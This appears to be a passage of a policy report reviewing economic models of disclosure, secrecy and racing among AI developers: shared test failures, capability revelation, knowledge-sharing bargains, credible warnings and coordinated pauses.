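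Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider paying firms to disclose failures. In their model, neither firm discloses without a reward and both do with a large one, but the best reward lies in between. With a cost of 0.6 and a winner-takes-all prize, it is about 0.07 per failure. Each firm is then equally likely to disclose everything or nothing, so half the time one firm discloses and the other doesn't. It is hard to imagine an AI regulator aiming for that, but the calculation shows that much of the benefit comes from relieving one firm of the need to race.

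Several of the model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to AI. Firms in the model choose a disclosure policy in advance and stick to it, and they cannot invent failures. A failed safety test is rarely as conclusive as a failure in the model. A firm in the model earns nothing from investing in a bad project, whereas a developer might make money for years from an AI model that harms other people. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, which is not true of all races. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite an estimate that when molecular biologists publish second, their papers receive only about 20 percent fewer citations. AI developers that come second often keep many customers too.

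### Harm to people outside the race

In *Negative results in science*, an earlier version of the work, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021) add a planner whose priorities differ from the firms'. They find that a planner who mainly wants to avoid bad investments may prefer signals to stay private. They have in mind cases such as a drug with side effects, where a failed project harms society much more than it harms the company. A planner who cares more about completing good projects, such as a vaccine that benefits many people, prefers disclosure.

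In this model, keeping AI test results secret only delays the harm that a dangerous AI system could do to millions of people with no stake in the company. A bad project goes ahead 25 percent of the time with or without disclosure. Secrecy moves the average date of the first investment from 0.69 to 1.82, which lowers the present value of the harm by about a tenth at a discount rate of 10 percent per unit of time. It also delays the benefits of good projects by just as much. A planner who cares as much about an accident next year as about one today gains nothing from secrecy.

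Delay may be worth more in reality than in the model, if governments or other companies use the time to prepare defences. Secrecy also has costs that the model leaves out. Testing is free in the model, so firms waste no money repeating a rival's failed experiment. In the model, a bad project also harms the public only if a firm invests in it. But a dangerous AI training method, like the one in this report's opening example, might cause an accident while a developer is still experimenting with it, and a warning could prevent that.

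The choice between secrecy and disclosure matters more when there are more competitors. If four firms disclose everything, they invest at 0.35 rather than 0.69, which is worse for the cautious planner. If they disclose nothing, adding firms strengthens the winner's curse and delays investment further.

Softening the competition does more than either disclosure or secrecy. If the firm that comes second receives 0.1 when the project is good, firms under full disclosure wait until time 1.04, and the chance that a bad project goes ahead falls from 25 to 12.5 percent. A planner who preferred secrecy when the winner took all may now prefer disclosure. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore advise regulators to deal with winner-takes-all competition first and to promote transparency once competition is milder.

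### Dead ends that nobody reports

Other economists have found that secrecy among competitors is wasteful. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that begin on a risky line of research, which leads either to a large prize or to a dead end. Each firm can switch to a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. The first firm to succeed on a line gets its prize. Firms patent their successes, which makes them public, but neither firm can see which line the other is working on or whether the other has hit a dead end.

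A firm that hits a dead end moves to the safe line of research. If it told its rival, the rival would move there too and compete for the smaller prize, so the firm says nothing and the rival carries on with research that cannot succeed. Akcigit and Liu call this the dead-end inefficiency.

Silence also misleads firms in the opposite direction. If a rival has announced no success for a long time, perhaps it has found a dead end and left. A firm that has made no discovery of its own, and has seen none from its rival, puts the probability that the risky line is good at

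μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt)

where μ is the prior and λ is the rate at which the rival makes discoveries. In an example that Akcigit and Liu base on the drug industry, the prior is 17 percent and the stronger firm makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5 percent a month. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's estimate has fallen to about 6 percent, and it switches to the safe line even if the risky one is good and its rival is still working on it.

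Both inefficiencies disappear if the firms share everything, because they work on the risky line until one of them gets a result and then move to the safe line together. In the example, full sharing cuts the firms' combined research on the risky line from 14.9 years to 11 years per successful drug, and the cost falls from $499 million to $382 million. Secrecy destroys about 12 percent of the total value even if the safe prize exceeds its cost by only one dollar, since any prize is enough to make a firm keep quiet.

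Firms could solve the problem by paying their rivals, through a mediator, to report dead ends. If the safe prize exceeds its cost by $10 million, a payment of $4.7 million to the weaker firm or $1.8 million to the stronger one would be enough to make it report, and would recover about $22 million in value. Akcigit and Liu do not consider the scheme practical, because a real mediator would not know the details needed to set the right payments, and a firm would have to prove that its dead end was real.

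Public information is always best in Akcigit and Liu's model, but it may do no good in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model. Bobtcheff and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of news that firms receive. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm needs a breakthrough before it can claim a prize. Hearing of a rival's dead end saves it from wasted work, and encouraging news does not let it claim the prize early. In the preemption race, a firm can invest whenever it likes and the absence of bad news is its only reason for confidence, so shared evidence lets it act sooner. The cost of research strengthens the case for sharing in Akcigit and Liu's model, since repeating a rival's work wastes money.

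AI developers face both situations. A developer trying to invent a reliable way of detecting deception in its models needs a breakthrough, and would save time and money by learning which approaches had failed elsewhere. A developer deciding whether to release a model that has passed its tests so far is closer to the preemption race. Evidence from rivals could lead it to release the model sooner, unless something else holds it back. Krieger found that drug companies respond when a competitor drops a similar project.

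### Two AI developers with similar technologies

The models above assume that a project is either good for every firm or bad for every firm, but two AI systems may share some flaws and not others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms whose technologies carry correlated risks. Each firm can deploy immediately, or spend the first period testing and then decide whether to deploy.

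The test, called a beta test, never raises a false alarm but may miss a danger. Deployment shows everyone for certain whether a technology is safe. A firm whose technology proves unsafe withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that deploys a safe technology first keeps more than half the market if the other firm joins later, perhaps because the first firm has gathered more user data or because customers find it costly to switch.

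Choi and colleagues assume that test results stay private. In their model, a firm learns about its rival's technology only by watching it in use. They do not compare private results with shared ones, and refer readers to Bobtcheff and colleagues for the effects of disclosure.

Suppose a safe technology earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 1. Each technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, so deploying without a test loses 0.10 on average. Tests are perfect, so firms can learn as much by waiting as by deploying early. But a firm that deploys first keeps 80 percent of the market instead of half.

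The larger market share from going first matters only if both technologies are safe, because if only one is safe, its firm gets the whole market anyway. When the risks are independent, both technologies are safe 20 percent of the time, so going first gains a firm 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, less than the 0.10 it would lose. More similar technologies make a race more likely because their risks are more correlated. When the correlation is 0.9, both are safe 43 percent of the time and the gain is 0.13, so each firm deploys immediately whatever the other does. Each can then expect 0.19, compared with 0.24 if both had waited.

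Fear of falling behind can start a race even when the risks are independent. If B deploys early, A can do the same and share the first period's market, which halves A's expected loss to 0.05. That is less than the 0.06 A gains by not falling behind. Each firm will therefore wait or rush depending on which it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both rush, a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

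Similarity can also have the opposite effect when tests are poor. Suppose the two technologies have exactly the same flaws, so each firm can learn whether its own technology is safe by watching the other deploy. Suppose also that the technologies have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, each test misses a quarter of unsafe technologies, and the first firm to deploy keeps only 60 percent of the market. The table gives each firm's expected profit over both periods, with A's listed first.

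| | B deploys now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys now** | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.16 |
| **A waits** | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.07 |

Each firm wants the other to go first and take the risk. Waiting is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both wait and earn a combined 0.14. They would have earned 0.20 if at least one had deployed. Economists call this free-riding, because the firm that waits gets the information from its rival's deployment without taking the risk.

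Choi and colleagues identify three regimes. If the first firm keeps 80 percent of the market, and the gain from a safe technology equals the loss from an unsafe one, a chance of danger between 50 and about 62 percent can lead to a race to the bottom, in which both firms deploy early although they would earn more by waiting. Between about 62 and 73 percent, there can be too little entry, as in the table. Above 73 percent, there is no distortion, because deploying early is so risky that the firms would wait whether or not they were competing.

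The percentages are high because, in the example, the loss is no larger than the gain. If an accident cost a firm ten times what a safe product earned, an untested deployment would lose money on average once the chance of danger passed 9 percent. In the first two regimes, the distortion also depends on how similar the technologies are and how well the tests work, and better tests can make a race more or less likely.

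The regimes describe what is good for the two firms. If an accident does enough harm to everyone else, and the two periods matter about equally, the best outcome for society is for both firms to wait. The firms in the table then make the right choice for the public, even though Choi and colleagues class it as too little entry. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does more damage. Learning from a rival's deployment is much less attractive if the first accident could be irreversible.

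Making firms pay for more of the harm would help, but only up to a point. In the model, the firms' joint interest matches society's if their share of the harm equals their share of the benefits. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 the firm earns, the firm should pay a quarter of the damage. The two firms would then be jointly better off waiting when waiting is best for everyone, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first mover's advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also want academic researchers to have more computing power, to make approaches to AI more varied. Open-weight models could reduce that variety if many developers build on the same one and inherit its flaws.

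### What would happen if the firms pooled their tests

Choi and colleagues' payoffs make it easy to work out the effect of sharing test results for the example in the table, though their paper does not include this calculation. The technologies have the same flaws, so a test of one is also a test of the other. Each test misses 25 percent of dangers, but both miss the same danger only 6 percent of the time. If the firms wait and pool their results, each firm's expected payoff is 0.18 instead of 0.07. Waiting is then the best choice for each firm and for the pair.

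Pooling test results is less reliable at getting firms to wait when being first matters more. Suppose the first firm to deploy keeps 90 percent of the market. If the firms keep their results private, both deploy immediately. If they pool them, both may wait, because a firm that expects its rival to wait earns 0.18 by waiting and 0.16 by deploying. But a firm that expects its rival to deploy earns 0.04 by waiting and 0.10 by deploying. The prospect of better evidence makes it possible for both to wait, but each firm still needs some reason to believe that the other will wait long enough to collect it.

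The discussion so far takes the tests as given. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, firms choose how much to spend on looking for harm, and whatever they find becomes public. Each competing firm puts less effort into looking than a monopolist would, because the effort takes resources away from winning the market. Total investigation can still be higher, since more firms are looking. This is more likely when luck plays a large part in who wins, because a firm then gives up less of its chance of success by spending time on safety.

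## Revealing capabilities and giving away discoveries

A warning about danger can also reveal to rivals how far a developer has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that developers in a race take the fewest risks when none of them knows its own or anyone else's capabilities.

In their model, developers race to build the first advanced AI system. Each developer's capability, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its performance is x − s, and the developer with the highest performance wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A developer gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − η if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, η, is how much a developer loses when a rival wins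 safely in its place, so if enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The best performer always wins this race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to competing states. If two competitors have performances k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

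where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and his co-authors described.

### Close rivals and distant ones

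Suppose two developers in a fully decisive race know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth 0.1s. This means the leader can raise its safety to Δ/0.9 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.9 or more, the leader takes every precaution. With a lead of 0.3, it cuts its safety to 0.33, and the chance of a disaster is 67 percent.

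A developer that knows only its own capability cannot react to how far ahead or behind it is. In equilibrium, it sets its safety at x/1.9, where x is its capability, up to a maximum of 1. A weak developer takes more risk because it is unlikely to win by being careful, while a strong one can be careful because it expects to win anyway.

Disclosing capabilities can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3. Under secrecy, the leader allows for a stronger rival than the one it has, and sets its safety at 0.79. If both capabilities become known, the laggard has no hope of catching up and the leader can take every precaution. Suppose instead that the capabilities are 2.5 and 2.2. Under secrecy, both developers feel strong enough to take every precaution. Once they know how close they are, the leader cuts its safety to 0.33.

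Averaging over all the capabilities that two developers might have gives the expected chance of a disaster in a fully decisive race.

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| **0.9** | 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| **0.5** | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **0.5** | 0 to 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

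Risk falls as the range of capabilities widens, because a developer can then gain less from skipping precautions than from being good at the work. It falls faster when capabilities are private, because a disaster then requires a weak winner, which means both developers must be weak. When capabilities are public, the two only have to be close in capability, which remains fairly likely even when the range is wide. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five developers, an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 3, the three risks are 33, 46 and 51 percent.

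A company that tests its models can't realistically stay ignorant of its own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers were close to being that ignorant, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. Today's developers mostly choose between keeping what they know about their capability private and making it public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge becomes riskier when decisiveness, m, reaches about 6. This is because developers who know they are level respond strongly to a change in decisiveness. In an even race, cutting safety by 0.1 raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points if m is 6, but by only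 about 2.5 if m is 1, so they stop cutting safety when it no longer helps them enough. A developer that knows only its own capability responds less, because it expects a larger gap between itself and its rival. Even in a decisive race, secrecy may reduce the risk very little. In the fully decisive version of the same example, the risk is about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public.

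It is hard to say how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when a technology improves on an existing one. They cite the atomic bomb as a race that changed. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they later went ahead with the first test although some scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI developers mostly get ahead by scaling up methods everyone knows, their race may be closer to the later stage, when revealing a narrow gap is most dangerous.

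### Evidence from the Cold War, and what a single race leaves out

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War examples to illustrate the effects of public and private knowledge. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. He offered no proof. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, was public proof of a small Soviet lead, and the Americans put up their own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it.

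The examples fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them with the model in mind. The examples also describe the same two countries, in the same month, as apparently far apart in one race and close together in another. The missile case does suggest that a boast can have the opposite effect to proof, because a rival may gamble if it believes it is behind but does not know by how much.

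In a summary for an online forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies published capabilities research while still investing in safety, which would not be expected in a fully decisive race. They tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is helpful, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. They also warn readers not to trust any single model too much, including their own.

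In one extension, the losing side can also cause a disaster, for example by testing an immature system. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the competitors know about each other. Weaker competitors take more care, because their precautions now matter even if they lose. But each competitor also benefits less from its own precautions and relies more on the other's, and this effect is stronger.

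Competitors in these models choose their safety levels only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can keep changing their speed in response to each other. If new AI systems stay hidden until release, a firm can speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if each would notice the other speeding up soon enough. Both may then gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to outside evaluators working on site. Openness makes no difference at low risk, when the firms will not keep to a safe pace anyway, or at high risk, when they can do so however long it takes to notice a rival speeding up.

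### Trading discoveries for restraint

A developer can show rivals what its models can do without explaining how they work. If it also shares the know-how, rivals can use it, and the leading developer might ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use nuclear power.

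In the model, two states can each do research in every period. A state profits more from a discovery while its rival doesn't have it. At some unknown point, a discovery will lead to transformative AI, which brings a large reward to the state that makes the breakthrough and continuing losses to the other. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race restarts permanently. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both have fewer accidents.

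Whether both sides will accept the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

In the same example, lower stakes make agreement harder. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer it.

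The outcome also depends on the profits from ordinary discoveries. If they are small, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out of the race without being offered anything. If they are very large, no bargain works, however far behind the laggard is, because the laggard wants to do its own research and the leader does not want to share. Large profits may be the main obstacle for AI companies, which can earn a great deal from each new model long before anyone builds a transformative one.

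Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing discoveries works. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind, until it can no longer threaten a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before then, so the leader may never offer the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could keep the money and race anyway. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

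The bargain can hold even when cheating is possible. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still prefer to keep its promise if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very harmful, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader shares discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. This arrangement can collapse if the leader has bad luck, makes too few discoveries, and runs out of them to share.

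Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their real-world case. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a simple ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons objected, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

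That record does not show that shared know-how caused the restraint, since many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies even find that countries became more likely to seek weapons after receiving civilian nuclear assistance, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made this less likely. An AI developer would face a similar risk if the discoveries it shared were useful for the work its rival had given up. Competition law might also prohibit an agreement between companies that one of them will stay out of a line of research.

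### If everyone published everything

The leading developer in Stafford and Trager's paper keeps its lead. Gan asks what would happen if every developer published all its findings about capabilities at once, so that none could keep a lead.

Developers in Gan's race hurry because they want to win the prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger. Full publication removes both reasons. Everybody works from the same knowledge, so nobody can finish ahead of the others. Each developer's research also changes the arrival date and the danger for the whole group in the same proportion, so a developer weighing the time it would save against the danger it would add makes the same comparison as the group would.

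Gan illustrates this with three developers, measuring the time from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Separate research, but no reward for finishing early** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
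| **Coordinated pace, which full publication would also bring about** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 percent is an assumption. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the coordinated pace reduces it to about 4 percent.

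Disclosure made firms in the preemption race invest sooner because they could still win the prize for being first. Publication removes that prize for Gan's developers, so they slow down.

The result depends on everyone publishing at once. A developer that published its findings six months late could be up to six months ahead, and in Gan's calibration that lead multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Developers that kept some of their research private would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could read the published findings without publishing their own.

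Gan also averages the developers' research efforts instead of adding them up, so pooling three companies' work does not by itself speed up progress. If their discoveries did add up, publication would at first make progress about 1.7 times as fast, given Gan's assumption that quadrupling research doubles the pace. The developers would then have to cut their research by more to reach the coordinated pace. Their incentives in the model would still lead them to make those cuts, but a real company that needed better products to satisfy investors might not.

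### Agreements to share research

Scientists face a milder version of the same problem. Whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, which gives scientists a reason to keep unfinished work secret, yet the great majority agree that they should share their results. The philosopher Michael Strevens tried to explain this in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017) by arguing that competitors who care only about credit could all gain from an agreement to share.

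His argument relies on the possibility that nobody will succeed. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of eventually reaching some goal and B has a 40 percent chance, and that help from the other raises these chances to 80 and 60 percent. If both would succeed, A gets there first 60 percent of the time. The table shows the results for these invented numbers.

| | A wins | B wins | Nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
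| **Neither shares** | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| **Both share** | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| **Only A shares** | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| **Only B shares** | 67% | 21% | 12% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between firms whose products compete weakly, so A and B need an enforceable agreement. Even then, A would be better off without the agreement if sharing helped B so much that A came first less than about 38 percent of the time when both would succeed.

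*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a post on an online forum, applies this reasoning to developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It concludes that they are unlikely to agree to share everything, partly because the people who run successful companies tend to think they are ahead and would give more than they got. An agreement to share only safety research looks more promising. It should have little effect on who wins, so any developer that cares at all about safety has a reason to sign. The post concedes that a developer might break its promise if a safety result would also improve a rival's models. That could happen often, given how much safety and capability research overlap.

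Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists often need no agreement to make them share their results. In Heesen's model, a project has several stages, and a scientist who finishes one can either publish it for credit or keep it secret to get a head start on the next. Publishing is the better choice if each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, or if the early stages earn more than that.

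Suppose there are two stages, each worth 16 units of credit, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both share, the faster one can expect 24 units and the slower one 8. Either would do worse by hiding results while the other shared. The faster one could then expect 23.25 units, and the slower one 5.75. Both therefore share, although the faster scientist could expect 27 units if both hid their results. Now suppose the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes a third as long as the first and earns the same credit. A scientist who keeps the first stage secret while the other shares can expect 17 units instead of 16, so both hide their results.

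The race to build AGI looks more like the second example, as the forum post points out, because whoever completes the last step may get most of the reward. Developers would then have little reason to share their intermediate results unless they had agreed to. Heesen suggests giving more credit for small contributions in science. Customers or regulators could similarly reward AI companies that publish useful safety methods, but the reward would have to be worth more than the head start the companies would give up.

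### What a leader gets in return

A leader that is far ahead can gain by proving it, if the laggard then stops cutting corners, but it can lose by explaining how it got there. In the fully decisive race with an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 1.2 ahead can take every precaution. If it gives away know-how that narrows the gap to 0.3, it has to cut its safety to 0.33 to stay in front. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build one. Heesen suggests this was partly because their paper had spurred on other teams. Galileo, by contrast, announced a discovery about Saturn in 1610 as an anagram, which established that he had been first without telling rivals what he had seen. An AI developer could similarly let an outside evaluator confirm a model's test scores without revealing how the company trained it.

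However, if only developers with a large lead publish their scores, rivals may infer from a developer's silence that the race is close. This problem does not arise in the race models because developers in them do not choose what to reveal.

Giving away safety techniques can also put a leader at a disadvantage. Neither race paper covers this case, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and finds a technique that halves the speed lost to precautions. It can raise its safety from 0.33 to 0.75 if it keeps the technique to itself, but only to 0.67 if it shares it, because the laggard can then go faster too. The leader has more reason to share if the laggard might win by luck or cause an accident along the way, since the laggard's precautions would then matter as well.

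An exchange is better for both developers. Suppose each has a different technique that halves the cost of precautions, and the two together reduce it to a quarter. If each keeps its own, the leader's safety is 0.67. If they swap, the leader can take every precaution and still win, and the laggard gains too because the winner's system is certain to work. A leader that trades capability research for the laggard's restraint has to hand the research over gradually, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, because it can withhold the next discovery if the laggard starts racing again but cannot take back one it has already published.

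## Warning a rival, and showing that one has stopped

A laggard can test a safety technique it receives, but a warning is harder to check, and the developer that sends the warning gains if its rival slows down. In the invented race between two firms that could each go slow or fast, each firm that went fast lowered both firms' payoffs by 30. At that level of harm, both went fast and got −10. If A falsely persuades B that the figure is 45, B goes slow while A goes fast, so A gets 60 and B gets −20. B knows that A has this motive, so it may also doubt true warnings.

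A little suspicion is enough to make a true warning useless. In the example of the training method, A's alarm raised B's estimate of the danger from 20 to 67 percent, well above the 50 percent at which B would stop. Now suppose B thinks there is some chance, m, that A would report an alarm whatever its test had found. After a warning, B's estimate is

0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2m) / (0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2m) + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9m))

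This falls below 50 percent once m is above about 12 percent. B then goes ahead with the method, even if it thinks A is more than 80 percent likely to be honest.

### Evidence that a rival can check

A may be able to prove what its tests found, for example by showing B the records. Economists have a standard argument, called unravelling, that a firm in this position will reveal everything. Suppose A's tests could put the chance of danger at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, with each result equally likely. A can show its result or keep quiet, but it cannot forge one. It wants B's estimate of that chance to be as high as possible.

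If B took silence to mean the average, 50 percent, A would show a result of 70 or 90. B would then realise that silence meant 10, 30 or 50, which average 30, so A would do better to show a 50 as well. Silence would now mean 10 or 30, so A would also show a 30. In the end, A keeps quiet only if its result is 10, and B knows that silence means 10.

If the method is safe, A would like to hide that from its rival, B. But A would rather look safe to customers or a regulator, so they would take its silence as a sign of danger. A developer with an alarming result may therefore want to show it to a rival and hide it from everyone else.

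The argument fails if B does not know whether A has a result. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A has run the test. A can then keep quiet about a result of 30 as well as one of 10, because B cannot rule out that A never ran the test. If A stays silent, B's estimate is 41 percent.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) describes a similar problem in public reporting by the world's largest companies. Most of them do not acknowledge any AI risks, so outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks well but says nothing from one that does not manage them. Companies that do disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism.

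A can also mislead B with genuine evidence. A's test wrongly raises an alarm for 10 percent of safe methods, so if A ran ten independent tests of this kind on a safe method, at least one would raise an alarm 65 percent of the time. A could show B only the record of that alarm, and B could confirm every detail of it. But if B suspects that A chose the record from ten, B's estimate should rise only from 20 to 28 percent. To be more convincing, A would have to show all ten results or tell B in advance which tests it was going to run.

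Proving a danger can also require A to reveal how capable its model is or how its tests work. A may then keep quiet about a real danger, so B can no longer take silence as a sign of safety. The unravelling argument also depends on B noticing the silence and working out what it implies, which experiments can test.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The labs set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for effects that lag behind their causes.

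The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem for a leader testing abilities that other developers' models do not yet have, because a developer far behind may be unable to repeat the tests. A close rival could repeat them, but it is also the most likely to cut corners if it learns from the warning how close it is to the leader.

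A's behaviour may persuade B when A's evidence does not. In the invented race, suppose B will go slow only if it sees A going slow too. A false warning then gives both firms 50, so B is better off than in the race even though A has deceived it. A's honesty therefore matters less to B, but B must be able to see what A is doing.

### Stopping when the other firm can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop might fail to do so.

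In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which further progress would raise its profit if its rival stood still with the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes. Suppose progress raises profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year. The hazard reaches 0.5 after about four years. From then on, a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too, because it would lose more from the added danger than it would gain in profit.

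Both firms know this. At the four-year point, either can end the danger by stopping, since the other will see it and follow at once. So neither goes further. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

Competing firms may still develop the technology further than one firm would alone. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for market share as well as trying to make their products more valuable. If one unit of time in the model is a year, a firm whose only rival was stuck at the starting point would stop after about 1.9 years, while two evenly matched firms may continue for about 3.5.

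### When news of a stop arrives late

Developers cannot always see at once that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag, the time a firm takes to find out what its rival has done. A firm that stops first falls behind during the lag, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing.

In the main example, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, so a race that never stops ends in disaster after a year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and both firms discount the future at 0.1 a year. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, compared with 1.18 times if both race forever and 0.74 times if the firm stops but its rival never does.

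If the average lag is a year, a firm that stops first can expect 4.7, provided the rival stops when it finds out. That is much better than racing. The advantage of stopping first disappears when the average lag reaches

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

where λ is the hazard, α and β are the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profit, and r is the discount rate. Here the limit is 15 years. With a hazard of 0.6 it would be seven, because firms have less reason to give up a race that is less dangerous. When the lag is longer than the limit, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain.

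With shorter lags the firms do stop, but each would rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition. If the lag averages a month, a firm whose rival has stopped can expect a payoff of 9.6 if it carries on until it finds out, compared with 9.1 for stopping first. But each month that both carry on lowers each firm's expected payoff by about 0.6, so it is not worth holding out for much more than a month. More generally, when detection is fast enough, firms stop later than they would with instant detection, and the expected delay is about as long as the lag.

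### Why faster detection can make things worse

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would respond to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a firm that never stops, whatever it sees. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took this view of China when he said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In the model, a firm that is certain its rival will never stop does best to race, because it gets 1.18 by racing and 0.74 by stopping alone.

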